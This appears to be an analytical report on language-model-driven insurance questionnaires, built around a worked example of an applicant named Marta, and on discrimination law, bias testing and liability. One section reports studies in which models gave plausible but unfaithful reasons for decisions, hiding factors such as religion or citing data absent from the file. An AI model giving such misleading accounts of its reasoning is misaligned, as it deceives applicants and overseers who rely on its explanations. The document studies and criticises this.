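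Marta gets 25 points for her kidneys, 15 for her mother's stroke and 10 for not exercising, for a total of 50. Rui, whose mother also had a stroke and who doesn't exercise, scores 25. Where the law requires actuarial justification, the insurer needs evidence for each factor and for the size of its effect.

The software refuses Marta and accepts Rui. The GDPR's rule on automated decisions entitles Marta to have a person review the refusal. If the reviewer sees only the score of 50, she can't tell that a mistaken inference led to the kidney question. The reviewer needs to see the predictions, and which questions the app skipped, for Marta and for other applicants.

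The insurer now owes Marta an explanation under the GDPR. In the United States, an applicant's right to specific reasons would depend on the state. A letter that gave her kidney function as the reason would be accurate, but it wouldn't reveal that a man with the same kidney function got the policy because nobody asked him about it.

### Equal risk, unequal questions

The same thing can happen to whole groups. Suppose 10% of each of two groups, M and N, have a condition that the insurer learns about only by asking. The app asks 90% of group M and 50% of group N about it, regardless of who has it, and everyone answers truthfully. The base premium is €400 a year, and the condition adds 50%, or €200.

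group M: 10% × 90% = 9% pay the surcharge, so the average is 400 + 0.09 × 200 = €418

group N: 10% × 50% = 5% pay the surcharge, so the average is 400 + 0.05 × 200 = €410

The score contains no protected characteristic and no proxy for one. Under it, everyone with a recorded condition pays €600 and everyone else pays €400. The inequality comes from the choice of questions, which is made before the formula runs.

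The €8 difference looks small because most people don't have the condition. Among those who do, the average premium is €580 in group M and €500 in group N.

If the surcharge matches the extra claims, both groups cost the insurer €420 a person. With groups of equal size, the insurer collects only €414 on average, so it will eventually raise the base premium. It breaks even at a base of €405.80, when group M pays an average of about €424, more than it costs, and group N pays about €416, less than it costs.

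Colorado's draft test would miss all this. Group M's original average of €418 is about 1% above the overall average, and the draft requires further testing only when the difference reaches 5%. Its check of individual variables wouldn't help either. The formula treats the same answer the same way for everyone, so adding the group to the regression would leave the weight of the recorded condition at exactly €200.

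Among customers who pay no surcharge, 1.1% of group M have the condition, compared with 5.3% of group N. Those in group N will therefore claim more, so the insurer would eventually notice the problem, but in life insurance this could take many years.

The practice may be unlawful under the traditional American standard, because two people with the same condition who pay €600 and €400 look like equal risks treated unequally. The insurer could reply that it classified both honestly on the facts it had, as underwriters have always done when one doctor's file is more complete than another's. That reply is weaker when the insurer's own software determined which facts were collected.

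Under European law, an insurer must be able to justify a neutral practice that puts one group at a disadvantage. EIOPA's *Opinion on AI Governance and Risk Management* (2025) excludes high-risk life and health systems, but it restates a general test from the European Commission's guidelines on sex discrimination. Insurers should remove proxies unless their use is objectively justified by a legitimate aim and is appropriate and necessary. Car insurers, for instance, may base prices on engine size even though men tend to drive more powerful cars, but they may not base them on the driver's height or weight.

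Under that test, an insurer could defend asking people with diabetes about their kidneys. It would have trouble defending the question it asked Marta, because it could first have asked why she takes metformin.

### Risk factors that a model proposes

ARQuest's designers wrote the list of risk factors themselves. An insurer could instead use a language model to generate new factors or rate the risk of each occupation. Burning Cost (2026), a blog about insurance pricing, gives the example of having a model group 10,000 occupation codes into five risk tiers. The model learned about occupations from text, so its tiers may reflect what people write about cleaners and surgeons as much as how long those workers live.

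Actuarial justification needs evidence from claims or mortality, which a model's opinion does not provide. The NAIC's draft guidance on accelerated underwriting also calls for an explanation of why a variable should raise or lower the risk. This requirement is a useful check on a human actuary, but a language model can satisfy it too easily. It can produce a fluent explanation of why marathon running lengthens life (runners are fit) or shortens it (hard exercise strains the heart).

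Evidence may also be impossible to collect, because the more specific a factor is, the fewer people there are to test it on. Suppose the model proposes "works nights in a bakery" and 500 customers fit the description. At the usual mortality of 2 deaths per 1,000 a year, the insurer expects 10 deaths among them in ten years. If 15 die, their mortality seems to be 50% higher, but even at the usual rate, 15 or more deaths would occur by chance about 8% of the time.

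*Design, Results and Industry Implications* (2025), a report on a benchmark of language models for insurance, lists "weak actuarial capabilities" as a common problem. Models have improved a great deal since then, but better arithmetic wouldn't supply the missing data on deaths, and a factor that does predict claims can still be a proxy for a protected characteristic.

The blog Burning Cost recommends that insurers check whether a new factor makes a protected characteristic easier to predict from the data, and that they record the model, the prompt and the purpose of each factor. This is sensible, but the record-keeping advice comes from an annex that EIOPA describes as illustrative, so the blog is wrong to present it as an EIOPA requirement.

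A factor can be well supported and still be illegal to use for a particular product. A life insurer in Portugal or the United States may generally ask Marta whether her mother had a stroke. A Medigap insurer may not ask for or use this information in underwriting, because US law treats a relative's illness as genetic information.

The ban on Medigap insurers also covers what a model infers. If a photo shows Marta at a charity walk for families affected by breast cancer, and the model records "mother: breast cancer" because of the caption, the insurer has obtained the forbidden information without asking for it. An insurer that uses one system for both products therefore needs a separate list of factors for each, and needs to filter the data as well as the questions.

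### How to test which questions people get

The most familiar test compares two applications that are identical except for one trait. *Testing software for non-discrimination* (2025) applied it to Italian car insurance, using a statistical test to check whether the typical difference between paired drivers' quotes was zero. For an adaptive questionnaire, the tester should compare the questions asked as well as the prices.

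Testing an underwriting model for discrimination by changing only the name on an application may miss bias triggered by how the applicant writes. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (Kearney, Binns and Gal, 2025) tested models in five fields, including medicine and law. The models changed their answers in response to clues about identity in people's writing. For example, they applied different standards of care to patients of different ethnicities with the same symptoms. If applicants type free text, a tester also has to vary how the same facts are written.

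Testing with matched applicants wouldn't reveal what happened to Marta. If the tester changes her sex and leaves the metformin in the file, the app will probably ask the fictional man about his kidneys too. The test shows whether sex itself changes the questions, but not whether the app relies on a fact that is misleading mainly when the applicant is a woman.

Running the same prompt more than once shows how much a model's answers vary by chance. *GenAI in Insurance Update* (2026), from the large reinsurer RGA, describes giving a model the same loosely worded prompt and synthetic medical file twice. One summary mentioned a family history of heart and metabolic disease but left out that the man didn't smoke. The other mentioned that he didn't smoke but left out the family history. A language model asked to compare the two summaries rated their similarity at 7 out of 10. With a more precise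 prompt that specified a list in a fixed format, the ratings were consistently 9 or 10.

Suppose the app asks Marta about her kidneys in 70 of 100 identical runs. Her refusal then depends partly on luck, because she would have been accepted in the other 30. This variation also makes a single matched pair nearly useless as a test for sex discrimination, because two runs of the same application would differ on this question 42% of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3). A tester needs many runs of each version before attributing a difference to sex.

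The third test counts how often the app asks each question in each group. It would catch both the gap between 90% and 50% and the metformin problem. But a difference in question rates isn't always a fault. An app should ask smokers about lung disease more often than non-smokers, and one group may have more smokers.

A better measure is the share of people with a condition whom the app fails to ask about it. In the example, this share is 10% for group M and 50% for group N. To estimate it, the insurer can put every question to a random sample of applicants and compare their answers with the questions the app would have chosen. Life insurers already do something similar when they send randomly chosen applicants for a medical examination.

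If the insurer has to estimate race from names and addresses, the racial gap in how often the app asks a question will look smaller than it is. Suppose the app asks the question to 90% of Black applicants and 50% of everyone else, and the race labels are as inaccurate as those Xin and colleagues found in North Carolina. The measured gap between people labelled Black and people labelled white would be about 25 percentage points instead of 40.

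An insurer that finds a gap must decide whom to question more. *Active Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2018) proposed varying how much information is gathered about each group or individual to even out a system's errors. *Emergent Unfairness in Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Off Research* (2021) objects that collecting more data about people whom institutions already watch closely is not neutral. An insurer can avoid this choice by asking everyone the extra questions. Both groups in the example would then pay €420, the amount they cost the insurer.

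### What studies of language-model decisions have found

No published study seems to have measured whether a language model asks some groups of insurance applicants more questions than others. The closest evidence comes from medicine, where a model recommends what to investigate. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* describes a study by Omar and colleagues that gave nine models 1,000 emergency department cases. Each case came in 32 versions with the same clinical facts but different social details, and the models produced more than 1.7 million outputs.

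The models recommended a mental health assessment six to seven times as often for some groups of LGBTQIA+ patients as for others. They also recommended advanced imaging more often for high-income patients. A model that chose insurance questions this way would ask gay applicants about depression more often, and so would find more of it among them even if it were equally common in other applicants.

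Within insurance, the best evidence concerns claims. In *Beyond the Binary*, Huang, Shamim and colleagues (2026) gave six models photographs and details of 1,388 damaged vehicles. They varied the claimant's gender field, whether the file included a name, and whether it included a written account of the accident. Each model assessed 16 versions of every claim, for 133,248 evaluations in all.

With full information, no model treated men and women significantly differently. Across all versions, nine comparisons showed significant differences, and eight of them involved claimants recorded as non-binary or "Not Specified". GPT-4o accounted for seven of the nine. In one version, it awarded $288 more on average when gender was not specified than when the claimant was a woman. Three models showed no significant differences.

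The "Not Specified" claimant was always called Taylor, and GPT-4o's preference for that category disappeared when the researchers removed the names. The model may therefore have been reacting to "Taylor", or to that name combined with the missing gender, rather than to the missing gender alone. Either way, the result of an insurer's test on one form layout may not hold for another.

The largest gaps come from lending. In *Hidden in the Reasons*, Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026) made 8,373 matched pairs from real American mortgage applications that lenders had denied. The applicant's finances were identical within each pair, but one version placed the home in an area with a large minority population and the other in a mostly white area with a similar income level. They then had four small open models assess every application under four different instructions.

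Three of the four models denied the minority-area version significantly more often. The worst case was Llama-3.1-8B with Hispanic areas in New York, where it denied 54.7% of the minority-area versions and 34.0% of the others. The fourth model, Mistral-7B, had almost no gap.

Telling the models to be fair had mixed results. Telling Llama-3.1-8B to ignore the neighbourhood's demographics cut its average gap from 12.0 to 5.6 points, but telling it to act as a fair-lending examiner raised the gap to 14.1. A general instruction to comply with anti-discrimination law raised Qwen2.5-7B's gap from 4.1 to 6.8.

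These figures probably overstate what a careful lender would see. The prompts stated the area's minority share but left out credit scores, so the models had little other information to use. The prompts also used a chat format that didn't match the models' training, which may have made the fairness instructions less effective. And the models are much smaller than those a large company would buy.

Summaries can be biased too, though the evidence is mixed. *Discrimination by LLMs* (2025) found bias when GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o made decisions but not when they summarised text, and found that instructions against bias worked considerably better on GPT-4o, the newer model. *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* had models summarise the care records of 617 older people in London, both as written and with the person's gender swapped. Google's Gemma played down women's physical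 and mental problems compared with men's, according to LSE's *AI tools risk downplaying women's health needs in social care* (2025).

In social care, a summary like that could keep a woman from getting help she needs. In life underwriting, it would make her look healthier and could give her a lower premium than men with the same records. An insurer therefore can't tell from a bias found in one use of a model who will be worse off in another.

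None of these studies tested the strongest models of late 2026. They show what an insurer needs to check, but not how large the problem is in a system bought today.

### Four ways to explain the refusal

The insurer could explain Marta's refusal by listing the contributions to her score:

- reduced kidney function, 25 points
- mother's stroke, 15 points
- no regular exercise, 10 points
- total 50, against a limit of 40

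Because the score is a sum, this list is exact. If the formula adds extra points for certain combinations, those points need their own line. The list would satisfy an American law that requires specific reasons, and Marta could check every item. But it would not mention metformin, because the prescription affected which questions the app asked but added no points itself. The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* ruling requires an explanation of the procedure "actually applied" to a person's data. On a natural reading, that includes how the app chose its questions.

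Another approach is to give the smallest change that would have altered the result. For Marta that is exercise, because without those 10 points she would score 40 and be accepted. This is useful advice because she can change her habits but not her mother's medical history. But exercise contributed the least to her score, so a letter that gave only this change would misstate the main reason. The CJEU has suggested that giving such a change could be enough for a simple credit score, but American laws on reasons require the insurer to explain why it refused, not what would have changed the result.

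The insurer can also change Marta's data and run the whole questionnaire again. Without metformin in the file, the app doesn't ask about her kidneys and she scores 25. This is the only explanation so far that exposes the mistaken inference. It takes more work because the questions may vary between runs, so the insurer has to repeat the questionnaire many times. The insurer might then report that she would have been accepted in 90 of 100 runs without the prescription.

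The easiest explanation to obtain is the one the language model writes itself. ARQuest already prompts its model for a short explanation of each predicted answer, and an insurer could do the same for each question. Suppose the model writes that it asked Marta, who is 45, about kidney disease because the condition becomes more common after 40. That explanation may have nothing to do with why she got the question, even though it sounds reasonable.

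### Whether a model's stated reason is the real one

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) argues that this text can persuade readers without reflecting how the model reached its decision. Its four criteria for an explanation are causal relevance, causal dependence, completeness and soundness. The remark about Marta's age would fail at least the completeness criterion, because it leaves out the prescription.

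*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) measured such omissions by using software to look for facts that changed a model's decisions but rarely appeared among the reasons it gave. The paper tested seven models on hiring, loans and university admissions. In one test on 2,500 synthetic loan applications, a sentence about the applicant's religion changed Claude Sonnet 4's approval rate, which was 3.7 percentage points higher for applicants from minority religions.

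When the religious detail changed the decision, the model cited religion in only 12.4% of its responses. In one pair, it explained the refusal by saying the applicant's debt was too high, and the approval by saying a good credit record outweighed the same debt. Anyone who read only the refusal would have seen an ordinary financial reason.

A model's stated reasons can also include things that aren't in the file. The prompts in the mortgage study by Agarwal and colleagues contained no credit history. Yet when a finance-trained model denied both versions of an application, it often cited credit history, and more often for minority areas. In Georgia, it gave this reason for 52.6% of the versions in Black areas and 45.9% of the matched versions in white areas.

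Mistral-7B, whose decisions had looked fair, gave the reason "Other" for 51.3% of its denials in Hispanic areas of New York, compared with 7.7% for the white-area versions of the same applications. American lending rules require lenders to give specific principal reasons, so an unexplained "Other" comes close to breaking them, and the borrower cannot tell from it what to correct. Instructions to be fair made this gap more common across the four models.

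There is evidence on the other side. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews experiments in which models used a hint in the prompt without mentioning it, but it also cites findings that written reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to do the task, as in a hard calculation. A model probably doesn't need written reasoning to choose a plausible next question. *Lie to Me* (2026) repeats a warning from earlier research that reasoning can look faithful while omitting key factors, and that models differ sharply in how easy they are to monitor.

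An insurer can test the reason a model gives for a question. *Position* (2026), which argues for training models to be more consistent, describes changing the facts that a model cited as decisive and checking whether its behaviour changes as the reason implies. If the stated reason for a question about kidneys is Marta's age, the insurer can change her age to 30 and run the questionnaire again. If the question still appears, and disappears only when the metformin is removed, the real reason is the metformin.

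A model's stated reason is a poor basis for a legal explanation until it has passed such a test. The GDPR requires the insurer to describe what it actually applied, and the state laws require it to give the real reasons, not just believable ones. Outside the high-risk class, EIOPA accepts that insurers may sometimes make up for limited explainability with more human oversight. Its opinion doesn't extend that flexibility to high-risk life and health underwriting, and more oversight wouldn't tell Marta why she was refused.

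The simplest solution is not to use the language model to calculate the score. The insurer can then explain exactly how points were assigned, rerun the model to explain the choice of questions, and use the explanations the model generates only to help testers decide what to investigate.

### A fixed list or free generation

A model that writes its own questions instead of using a fixed list can follow up an unclear answer, use simpler words, or ask a deep-sea welder about hazards that no standard form covers. A long fixed list also causes technical problems. Silva and colleagues found that giving the model the full text of every question made it slower and more prone to errors, while giving it only the names of the risk factors left out important detail.

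If every applicant's questions are unique, nobody can count how often each group gets a given question. The insurer would first have to sort thousands of differently worded questions into topics, probably with another language model, which would make its own mistakes. The insurer would also have little claims evidence for unusual answers, and it couldn't have a regulator or lawyer check the wording beforehand.

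It is therefore better to take any question that can affect the decision from a fixed, approved list. If every applicant also answers the same core questions, the model chooses only among the rest, and the insurer can monitor those choices by group. Applicants save less time this way, but answering fifteen more multiple-choice questions takes a few minutes, which is short for a policy that may last twenty years.

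Free generation can still be useful outside the underwriting decision. A model could suggest new questions based on old claims files, for actuaries and lawyers to approve or reject for the list. It could also help an applicant understand an approved question, as long as the approved wording stays on the screen and her answer refers to that wording.

### Who answers for a fault

Three companies may have contributed to the decision to refuse Marta insurance. A developer trained the language model, a software supplier built the questionnaire around it, and the insurer used the result to turn her down.

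Marta's claim is against the insurer, which made the decision and normally owes her the explanation and the human review. EIOPA states that insurers are ultimately responsible for the AI systems they use, whether they build or buy them. If a supplier won't reveal how its product works, EIOPA expects the insurer to make up for this with contract terms, outside audits or its own tests. American regulators take much the same view, and New York doesn't let an insurer withhold reasons by citing a vendor's trade secrets.

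The supplier mostly answers to the insurer and to regulators. If the questionnaire is a high-risk system, the EU AI Act will make the supplier responsible for its design, testing and instructions from December 2027. The supplier would then be responsible for a stopping rule that fails to account for family history. If the insurer rewrote the rule to shorten the form, the insurer would be at fault, and a substantial enough change could also give it the supplier's legal duties.

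The developer is furthest from Marta. The AI Act requires the developer of a general-purpose model to tell companies that build on it what the model can and can't do. But the developer usually doesn't know which questions an insurer has listed, and it can't test their effect on applicants. The EU's new product liability rules, which cover products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, treat software as a product. They provide compensation for harm such as injury or damaged property, so an unfairly refused policy would not by itself qualify.

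When a developer replaces its language model, the app may start asking different people different questions, even though neither the supplier nor the insurer has changed anything. In the claims study by Huang and colleagues, GPT-4o produced seven significant differences and its successor GPT-5 only one, but the next update could increase the number again. Huang and colleagues recommend a new fairness audit after every change of version. The insurer can do this only if its contract guarantees notice of the change and access to the old version for comparison.

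The Society of Actuaries' *Actuarial Intelligence Bulletin* (2026) describes a hypothetical AI agent that produces a bad prediction after calling three language models, two image systems and a separate risk score, all from different vendors. If nobody logged the versions and responses in enough detail, it could be technically impossible to work out which vendor's product failed. The log for Marta's application would have to show the pharmacy entry, the predicted diabetes, her correction, and that the kidney question came afterwards.
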